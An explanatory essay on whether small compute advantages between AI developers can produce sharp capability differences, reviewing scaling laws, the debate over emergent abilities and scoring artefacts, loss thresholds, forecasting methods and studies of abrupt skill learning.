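# Capability thresholds in AI: when a small compute advantage produces a difference in kind

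## What is a capability threshold, and why would a small compute margin matter at one?

A capability threshold in AI is a level of ability at which a small further gain causes a large change in what a system can do or in what follows from it. Thresholds matter for competition between AI developers, and between countries, because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress and rivals rarely have equal amounts of it. A developer's compute margin is the ratio of its usable computing power to a rival's, and a ratio between about 1.2 and 4 counts as small. A small margin normally produces a somewhat better model, but if a threshold lies between the two developers, the same margin might give the leader something that the rival lacks altogether.

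### Compute, loss and the other yardsticks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model's loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. Researchers often measure loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A loss of 1.8 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens.

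A scaling law relates the two quantities. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the common form

L(C) = A · C^(−α) + L₀

where C is training compute, L is loss and L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Their main values, which go back to the "Chinchilla" scaling study of 2022, are A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. The part above the floor is the reducible loss, and α sets how quickly compute wears it down.

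Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithms became 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

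Loss is a poor guide to what a model is good for, so researchers also use measures closer to practical ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then reports a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

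### The smooth baseline

All the evidence from scaling laws indicates that a little more compute gives a little less loss. Doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−α), so an exponent α of 0.05 gives a 3.4% cut. Published estimates of α differ. Gundlach and his co-authors' main value is 0.155, which gives a cut of about 10%, but they also consider an older fit with 0.057, which gives 3.9%. Even a 10% cut is modest in absolute terms. At 10^26 operations, the level on which US rules have focused, their formula puts the reducible loss at 0.100 nats and the total loss at 1.800. A rival with twice the compute would reach a total of 1.790.

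The ECI also rises gradually with compute. Cunningham and colleagues, economists at METR and several universities, regressed ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute and found a slope of roughly 6.5 points per e-fold (2.72-fold) increase. Doubling compute therefore adds about 4.5 points.

| Compute margin | Cut in reducible loss, α = 0.05 | Cut in reducible loss, α = 0.155 | Gain in ECI points |
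|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.9% | 2.8% | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 3.4% | 10.2% | 4.5 |
| 4 times | 6.7% | 19.3% | 9.0 |

For a sense of scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. A doubling is thus worth rather more than a quarter of the distance from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.8. It is also worth about three months of ordinary progress. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and one widely used estimate has algorithmic efficiency tripling annually, so effective compute grows 12 to 15 times a year. (A newer estimate of tenfold yearly gains from algorithms would bring the three months down to about two.)

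These numbers assume that the gains from chips and algorithms multiply, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They sketch an extreme case in which capability, measured in effective compute, grows with the square of physical compute as long as good algorithms are plentiful. In that case, a developer with twice the chips would have four times the effective compute and a nine-point lead on the ECI. This is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated that the real exponent is two, but it means the baseline could understate the effect of a compute margin.

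### Convergence, and the question it leaves open

Diminishing returns suggest that compute margins should matter less and less. Gundlach and colleagues argue this by comparing two developers with deliberately unequal budgets. One spends $1,000 on training every year. The other starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 each year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8.

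The developer with the larger budget pulls ahead at first. But each further multiplication of its budget removes a fraction of a shrinking reducible loss, while shared improvements keep moving the developer with the smaller budget down the same curve. With the main parameter values, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.2 nats after a little more than three years. After ten years, the gap has fallen below 0.1 nats, even though the frontier budget is more than 300,000 times the small one. With the lower exponent of 0.057, the gap still rises and then falls, but it peaks after about ten years.

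Gundlach and his co-authors support their theoretical model with limited evidence from real AI systems. Commercial models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have closed much of the gap with the best one on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. But when the researchers compared models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

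A race between $1,000 and a fortune is also a different problem from a race between two large developers, one of which has twice the chips, though the same formula covers the second case. If the ratio of their compute stays fixed, the gap in loss is a fixed share of the reducible loss, about 10% for a doubling, so it shrinks as both developers scale up. On the ECI, a doubling gives a lead of 4.5 points that does not shrink, because the index has risen roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Neither scale has a natural unit for judging how much a point or a nat matters, so the leader's advantage has to be judged by what the leader can do that the follower cannot.

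Gundlach and colleagues suspect that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls, but they allow that some are closer to abrupt jumps and that very small differences in loss may go with large differences in capability. They give the example of elementary mathematics, where a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict a small set of tokens. In a hypothetical case, one token in 10,000 is a digit that only arithmetic can supply. A model that guesses among ten digits has a loss of 2.3 nats on that token, and a model that can do the sum has a loss near zero. Averaged over all text, the difference is 0.00023 nats, about a fortieth of the reduction in loss from doubling compute at 10^26 operations. A loss gap that looks negligible can therefore include an entire skill. The example leaves open whether models learn such skills abruptly or get a few more sums right with every doubling.

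Competition is their other exception. In a game or a conflict, each side looks for situations the other handles badly, and a slight edge in skill can decide most contests, as in a sprint. They add that diminishing returns may come back once both players approach perfect play.

### In the score, in the ability, in the consequences

People can mean different things when they say that AI "crossed a threshold", and a compute margin matters more under some of these meanings than others.

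Some apparent jumps in ability come from how a test is scored. If a ten-digit product counts only when every digit is correct, a model that gets nine digits right scores zero. The model may improve steadily while its score stays at zero, and then the score climbs quickly. Much of the dispute over emergence, the appearance in larger models of an ability that smaller ones lack and that was not predicted from them, is about how many reported jumps are of this kind. A developer that is ahead on such a test can report a much higher score than its rival even though, by any finer measure, its model is only slightly better.

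A threshold in the ability would be a change in the model itself. Below some scale, the model guesses at sums from surface patterns, and above it, the model has a procedure that works on sums it has never seen. The leader then has an ability that the follower lacks, and the difference would remain under any grading scheme. The follower can still gain the ability by adding compute.

The consequences of AI can change abruptly even when a model's ability rises smoothly. A company saves little from an AI system if it has to check every output, but it saves a great deal once errors are rare enough to stop checking. The consequence that worries people most is AI research that no longer depends on people. Cunningham and colleagues think that fairly small gaps in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in power if progress became self-sustaining, meaning it kept speeding up without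 growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Such a lead could outlast the compute margin that produced it, because the leader's position would then depend on what it had done with the ability in the meantime.

All three can be sharp or gradual, and comparing them with a compute margin requires a measure of sharpness. One such measure is the transition width, the factor by which compute must grow for success on a task to rise from 10% to 90%. A narrower width means a sharper threshold. Suppose that success follows an S-curve (a logistic function) in the logarithm of compute, and that one developer has twice the compute of another. The gap between their success rates is largest when they sit equally far on either side of the curve's midpoint. In that position, if the width is 2, the leader succeeds 90% of the time and the follower 10%. With a width of 10 the figures are 66% and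 34%, and with a width of 100 they are 58% and 42%.

So a twofold margin produces a difference in kind only where the transition is about as narrow as the margin. A width of 10 is already too broad. It corresponds to about 15 ECI points, nearly the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Two developers who are both far below the midpoint, or both far above it, will also have nearly the same success rate, however steep the curve is.

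### The reactor and the chimpanzee

Much of the intuition that small quantitative differences can have drastic effects comes from two comparisons. Both appear in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, who states them more carefully than the people who repeat them.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The team had stacked uranium and graphite bricks into a pile. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to k new neutrons, so a burst of neutrons would grow if k was above 1 and die away if it was below. Each layer of bricks raised k a little. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the critical point between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team held the reaction down with rods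 that absorb neutrons. When Fermi had one rod pulled out a further twelve inches, k rose to 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

Fourteen doublings multiply the neutron count by about 16,000. At this threshold, one layer of bricks in 57 separated a pile that did little from one with a runaway reaction. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that the analogy concerns only a pile's quick passage from inert to reactive, not how much more powerful nuclear weapons were than earlier explosives.

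Yudkowsky's account also covers delayed neutrons, which popular versions tend to leave out. About 0.6% of the neutrons in a pile emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Fermi's k was 0.9946 counting only the prompt neutrons, which is below the critical point, and the delayed neutrons gave him minutes in which to act. If a 0.6% rise in total k had brought the prompt-only figure to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a more recent retelling on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that Fermi was safe partly because he ran the pile at low intensity, where no unknown effect pushed k from 1.0006 to, say, 1.02.

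The speed of a runaway process therefore depends on the delay in the feedback as well as on whether the factor exceeds 1. In AI, this delay is the time it takes to use a more capable model to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky expects that time to be short if an AI can improve its own code, and long if it has to wait for new chip factories. The reactor is not evidence about AI. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy, and he uses the same number k to describe opposing views, including one in which returns to machine intelligence stay below 1 and progress fizzles out. The pile shows that a process can have a sharp threshold in its inputs, but whether AI research has one needs to be measured.

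The comparison with chimpanzees looks more like data. Human brains are usually said to be about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and only humans have science and cities. If a threefold difference in brain size produced that gap, the argument goes, a threefold difference in compute might produce a similar one.

Yudkowsky puts the ratio of brain sizes at around four, but he thinks the comparison provides very little evidence about returns to brain size, because most of the differences between the two species are almost certainly in the algorithms. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner. He concludes only that the path to human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against the claim that steady gains in cognition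 always need exponentially growing hardware. He also suggests that part of the human advantage may have been a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge across individuals. None of this isolates the effect of a fourfold increase in hardware with everything else held fixed, which is the relevant case for a compute margin between two developers with similar algorithms.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection to the comparison in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution was selecting for reproductive success, not the ability to build a civilisation, and that a process that smoothly improves one quantity can produce sudden changes in others. AI developers do target usefulness, so in his words "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear." Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates this objection into two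 claims. One is that the human breakthrough would have come more gradually if natural selection had favoured skill at culture from the start. The other is that people, unlike evolution, will keep optimising for whatever makes their AI systems more capable.

The reply gives a persuasive reason to expect the smooth baseline to hold for abilities that developers train for and measure. It is weaker for other abilities. Christiano's premise is that untargeted features are the ones that change suddenly, so an ability that no developer is aiming at, or that no benchmark covers, could still arrive abruptly. Steady progress in usefulness can also produce a threshold in the consequences, since a company can stop checking an AI system's work on a particular day even if the system improved at the same pace all year.

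## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or does the scoring make it look so?

In 2022, researchers at Google, Stanford and other institutions collected dozens of cases in which small language models failed completely at a task and larger ones did not. A year later, three researchers at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. If a jump comes only from the scoring, a compute advantage raises the score without producing a new ability.

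### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." On a graph of score against training compute, the line for such an ability stays flat at the level of random guessing, then climbs well above it. Someone who saw only the flat part would have no reason to expect the climb.

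Many of the cases in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" use few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples and a new problem into the prompt, without training the model further. One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Scores for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, the amount used to train the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Scores for Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at about 10^23 operations.

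Another case is the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its design was the problem and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10^23 operations, also failed. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, then beat chance without that change.

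| Task | Last model at or near chance | First model clearly above it | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | about 2 |
| Word in Context | Chinchilla, about 5 × 10^23 operations | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 operations | about 5 |
| MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects | models with about 10^22 operations | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 operations | about 30 |

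The last column gives the distance between two models that happened to exist, and the score could have risen above chance anywhere between them. This distance does not measure the full width of the transition, because a model can score clearly above chance and still get most questions wrong. The two models are about a factor of two apart only in the arithmetic case.

Wei and colleagues did not think the thresholds were fixed. They list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance and the largest GPT-3 did not. The two models had used almost the same compute, 2.9 × 10^23 and 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so the difference probably came from better data or a better design. Following written instructions at first seemed to require 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.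 Training models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit addition at 9 × 10^19 operations, about 1/250 of the compute at which GPT-3 began to manage three-digit addition from a prompt alone.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) claimed that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and it anticipated the main objection, that all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answer as they grew, even while their scores stayed near the level of guessing. The paper described hidden progress as an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a category.

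### When every part has to be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a quantitative theory. They start from the smooth baseline and suppose that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power of its number of parameters N:

loss per token = (N/c)^(−α)

where c and α are positive constants. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. The probability of getting one token right is therefore

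p = exp(−(N/c)^(−α))

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now let the answer have n tokens, let the marker accept only a perfect answer, and let the errors be independent of each other. The expected score is then p^n.

Take an answer of ten digits, with one token per digit. A rise in p from 0.80 to 0.90 lifts the score from 11% to 35%. Someone who counts wrong digits instead sees the average fall from two to one, which looks far less dramatic. At p = 0.5 the score is 0.1%, so a test with 100 questions will usually record zero, and a model that gets half its digits right looks as hopeless as one that gets a tenth of them right. At p = 0.99 the score is 90%. (The same arithmetic applies to long tasks made up of many steps.)

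Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent. If a model tends to get either the whole answer right or most of it wrong, its score will be higher than p^n. They keep p^n as an approximation because its curves resemble the published jumps.

Multiple-choice scoring can also distort measured progress. A model gets the point if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one, but any increase up to 49% leaves the score at zero.

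They tested the theory on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, scores on four- and five-digit answers showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers at a rate above chance, but too low for the original tests to detect. As the p^n rule predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer.

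For models they could not query, they used the published BIG-Bench results. At most five of the 39 preferred BIG-Bench measures showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of cases used either exact matching or multiple-choice marking. The count alone proves little, because a measure used for many tasks will also appear in many of the claims. A better test is to score the same outputs with a different measure, which they could do for LaMDA. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice marking, the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten families of models, some jumps will appear by chance.

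In their last experiment, they deliberately made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models, where they knew of no reports of this happening. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a measure that counts only images reconstructed with an error below a cutoff. For some cutoffs, larger networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images. Networks that classified handwritten characters gave the same result when a point required several correct classifications in a row.

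These experiments prove that scoring can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that it created every jump on Wei's list. Schaeffer and colleagues say in the paper that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less guarded when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

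### Wei's defence

Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Jason Wei had already answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, the year after his own paper. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under a more lenient measure, but denies that this makes them unimportant. He argues that if someone asks for 15 + 23, the answer has to be 38. While 37 may be closer than −2.591, it is no more useful, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

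All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for many practical purposes. A program that fails to run because of one wrong character is worthless until someone corrects it. In such cases, the jump in the score reflects a jump in usefulness, even though nothing abrupt has happened inside the model. All-or-nothing scoring makes less sense when a person can quickly correct a nearly right answer, because a rival with a slightly worse model then loses only a little time.

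Wei also argues that gentler measures do not always remove the jump. One BIG-Bench task asks a model to convert text from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, and the loss on the right answer itself has a large kink. On another set of results, several measures that give partial credit all rise steeply at the same scale. He also cites cases in which performance worsens over several model sizes before rising sharply. For example, asking models to reason step by step before answering makes small models worse and large models much better. The p^n rule cannot produce this pattern, because it assumes that p only increases with scale.

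Wei's claim about prediction is his most relevant to small compute advantages. GPT-4's developers predicted its loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute. Wei writes that other behaviours are "not predictable even with 2x less compute." If so, a developer with half the leader's compute could have no warning of what the leader's model can do. But he does not support the claim with results from a series of models that each use twice the compute of the one before. The closest evidence in his post is GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic between 7 and 13 billion parameters. An improvement that is hard to predict also need not be sudden. A score can rise above chance at a point nobody foresaw and then need a hundredfold increase in compute to become good.

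The p^n rule also assumes that abilities are smooth functions of the probability of each token. In slides on the mirage paper, Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) doubts that this is true of many of the abilities people care about. The group also notes that abrupt transitions are common in mathematics. In a random graph, for example, groups of fully connected points appear quite suddenly as the number of links grows. *Are Emergent Abilities a Mirage?* tests the rule on sums, where the answer is a short string of digits, and sums suit the rule unusually well. There is also some direct evidence of abrupt change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and the use of vocabulary.

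### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, provided the most systematic evidence that scoring alone doesn't explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size and however much text they were trained on.

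On eight of the 12 sets, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. On these four, every model scored at the level of guessing, which is about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, until its loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then rose gradually.

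Du and colleagues then repeated the test on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the model assigned to the right option also stayed flat until the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement did not show knowledge of the answers. On these four-option tests, a model that always assigns 100% to option A has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always assigns 25% to each option has a score of 0.75 (lower is better). A model can therefore halve its score without learning anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models did not score that low before the loss reached 2.2.

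They use the same argument against the mirage paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. On the four BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's jump had disappeared, they calculate that only the largest LaMDA had a better Brier score than guessing. This result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it depends on an assumption about how the paper scaled its numbers. They make a similar point about another team's finding that the probability of right answers rises smoothly. The probability of wrong answers can rise too, in which case the model has learned what an answer looks like but not which one is correct.

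This challenges the view that continuous measures always make the jump disappear. But the team did not try those measures on the mathematics problems, where exact marking is most likely to distort the results. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers cannot use it as a reference point.

For a small compute lead, the shape of the curve matters more than the exact threshold. Du and colleagues' formula for an emergent ability sets performance to zero above the threshold loss and requires only that it rise as the loss falls further, which would allow a sudden jump. But the scores they measured rose gradually from the level of guessing. They could see this in some detail because they saved a copy of each large model about every 43 billion tokens of training. That gave them more than 20 copies between one and two trillion tokens,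 a range over which training compute doubles. Under the scaling law of Gundlach and his co-authors, which has a loss floor of 1.7, doubling the compute would lower a model's loss from 2.20 to roughly 2.15. If a follower's model were at the threshold, it would score at the level of guessing, and a leader's model with twice the compute would be only slightly past the point where scores start to rise.

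### Forecasting from small models

More recently, researchers have focused less on whether emergence is real than on whether developers can forecast it. They aim to use small, cheap models to predict a large model's scores on "downstream" tasks, which are the tasks people use to test a finished model.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling on average. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a simple curve when plotted against the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or followed an S-curve with a late breakthrough. Only the last pattern resembles emergence, so the remaining 61% is not the share of abilities that appear suddenly. On several of the tasks with other patterns, more compute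 would have left a developer's score unchanged or lowered it.

The pattern can also differ between research groups. Lourie and colleagues compared two groups' results on the same ten tasks and found that three scaled differently. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in the other's, which used a different number of answer choices. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one set of results because the models' losses were too similar. Some reported irregularities may therefore come from the test, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, and better methods might remove them. One group used models of at most a billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

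*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 downstream tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual method of fitting an S-curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. Errors this small suggest that unforeseen jumps are uncommon on ordinary benchmarks, although an average over 66 tasks could hide a few large errors.

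Researchers still disagree about how much a model's loss reveals about its capabilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same perplexity (a measure that rises and falls with loss) have the same capabilities, even if nobody can predict what those will be. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on downstream tasks. The first view fits the results of Du and colleagues, who held the training text and model design fixed. The second probably fits rival developers better, because they do not share their data or designs. On whether scoring makes abilities seem to appear suddenly, *Small-Scale Experiments* says that well-chosen measures remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. Some of the rest may come from differences between training runs that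 start from different random numbers.

### What twice the compute buys

The p^n rule implies a transition width. With compute C in place of the number of parameters, which changes the constants but not the form, the score on an answer of n parts is

score = exp(−n · (C/c)^(−α))

The score is 10% when n · (C/c)^(−α) equals 2.30, and 90% when it equals 0.105. To go from 10% to 90%, the loss per part has to fall by a factor of about 22, so compute has to grow by a factor of 22^(1/α). That factor doesn't depend on the number of parts, so a longer answer raises the compute needed for both scores but doesn't change the ratio between them.

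The width therefore depends on α, which sets how quickly the loss on that task falls. In the table, the follower gets each of ten parts right 80% of the time, so it scores 11%. The leader has twice as much compute as the follower.

| α for the task | Follower's score | Leader's score | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | 11% | 13% | about 440 million |
| 0.5 | 11% | 21% | about 480 |
| 1 | 11% | 33% | about 22 |
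| 2 | 11% | 57% | about 5 |

The first row uses Gundlach and his co-authors' exponent for text in general, and the leader's advantage there is trivial. For a doubling to produce the worked example's rise from 11% to 35%, α would need to be about 1.1, seven times the first row's value. A transition width of two would require an α of about 4.5. The ReFORM Reading Group's slides show that the formula can give an almost vertical curve, but only with an α of 10. A single skill can improve faster than the average over all text, but how much faster has to be measured, and Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration.

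Their theory thus supports a stronger conclusion than the one they emphasise. If all-or-nothing marking of a smoothly improving model fully explained the apparent jumps, a twofold advantage would rarely separate a developer that can do a task from one that cannot, even under the harshest marking. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because the four GPT-3 models increase in size by factors of about 4, 5 and 26, and a jump within a single doubling could fall between two of them unnoticed.

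Wei and colleagues established that important scores can rise above chance at a scale nobody predicted. In arithmetic, this happened between two models about a factor of two apart. A small advantage can therefore have unpredictable effects, but this doesn't make it decisive, because they did not show a score going from 10% to 90% over such a gap. Du and colleagues looked more closely and found a threshold that remained when they changed the measure, but performance improved gradually beyond it.

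The amount of compute at which an ability appears also varies between developers by more than the margin in question. GPT-3 and LaMDA began to do the same sums at compute levels that differed by roughly a factor of five, and PaLM, with about the same compute as GPT-3, managed 14 tasks that GPT-3 could not. A developer with half as many chips as a rival could therefore reach an ability first if its data or methods were better.

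Most of this evidence comes from averages over large tests, which could hide sharper changes. The MMLU test that Du and colleagues used has 14,042 questions on dozens of subjects. If a model learned each skill abruptly but at a different time, its average score would still rise gradually, and a twofold advantage in compute could still determine who has a given skill at a given moment.

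## What changes inside a model when it acquires an ability?

Researchers who follow one skill through one training run often see no progress for a long time and then a jump, even with continuous measures. The changes inside the model at that moment determine whether extra compute makes an ability possible or only more likely.

### Many jumps under one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for abrupt learning and a smooth loss curve to coexist. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and an efficiently trained model acquires the most useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps on a share of text

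p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

A model with the first n quanta still makes errors on text that requires any of the others. Adding up the shares of text that require each missing quantum gives a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α), which has the form of an ordinary scaling law. Each new quantum suddenly improves the model's predictions on a tiny share of the text, but there are so many quanta that the average loss appears to fall smoothly.

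The number of quanta a model learns, n, depends on its size and its training data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the parameters doubles n. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, n grows with the amount of data raised to the power 1/(α+1). For example, if a skill comes up once in a million samples and takes 1,000 examples to learn, a model will acquire it after about a billion samples, and a model trained on only half a billion will not have it at all.

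On this theory, a compute advantage makes a bigger difference than the loss suggests. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. With that α, if the leader had twice the follower's compute and split the advantage evenly between a larger model and more data, it would have about 38% more quanta. Its reducible loss would be less than 3% lower, because the additional quanta are rarer than any the follower has.

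Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask required a small network to tell whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks.

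The results were less clear for real language. When they tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size, it sometimes dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta at once. That is possible, but improvement would also be gradual if skills were not discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also points out that if the usefulness of quanta falls in exact inverse proportion to their rank, the theory predicts no gain from adding parameters, which contradicts observation. Work cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) is more favourable to the theory. Researchers split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

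### The same model, trained hundreds of times

Training starts from random numbers and usually presents the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Researchers who study scaling usually train one model of each size, because large runs are expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

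In the main task, models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. The smallest models all failed. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy one, and as size increased further, more runs landed in the high-accuracy cluster. The most common result therefore jumped at a certain size, even though the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. Anyone who had trained only one model of each size would probably have seen a sudden jump in accuracy, at a size that depended partly on luck.

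Highly successful runs first appeared, abruptly, when the models had three layers, or when each layer had two attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task, and it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. In a second task, models learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and were then tested on 60. One-layer models counted almost perfectly within the range they had trained on, but none could count beyond it, however wide the layer was.

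A follower whose model is just below the minimum capacity cannot succeed by repeating the run, even though going from two layers to three enlarges a model by only about half. If both models are above the minimum, the follower's smaller model may succeed where the leader's fails. More compute does not guarantee better odds of success. On the counting task, widening the network at first lowered the average score because fewer runs succeeded.

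To check whether strict marking had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues scored each sum by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure. The two clusters remained. They also found clusters when they retrained a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, an exam-style test. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some runs stayed near zero and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher.

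A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model is not giving valid answers, so in most of these runs the model gained or failed to gain the format of the test, not knowledge of its subjects. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably reached the level of guessing with only 10% MMLU questions. But besides having three times the parameters, it went through its data five times instead of two, so it had roughly seven times the compute.

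A test of English grammar shows that scale can also make errors more consistent. Models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("does"), and a simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary ("doesn't"). The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Models with three layers scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

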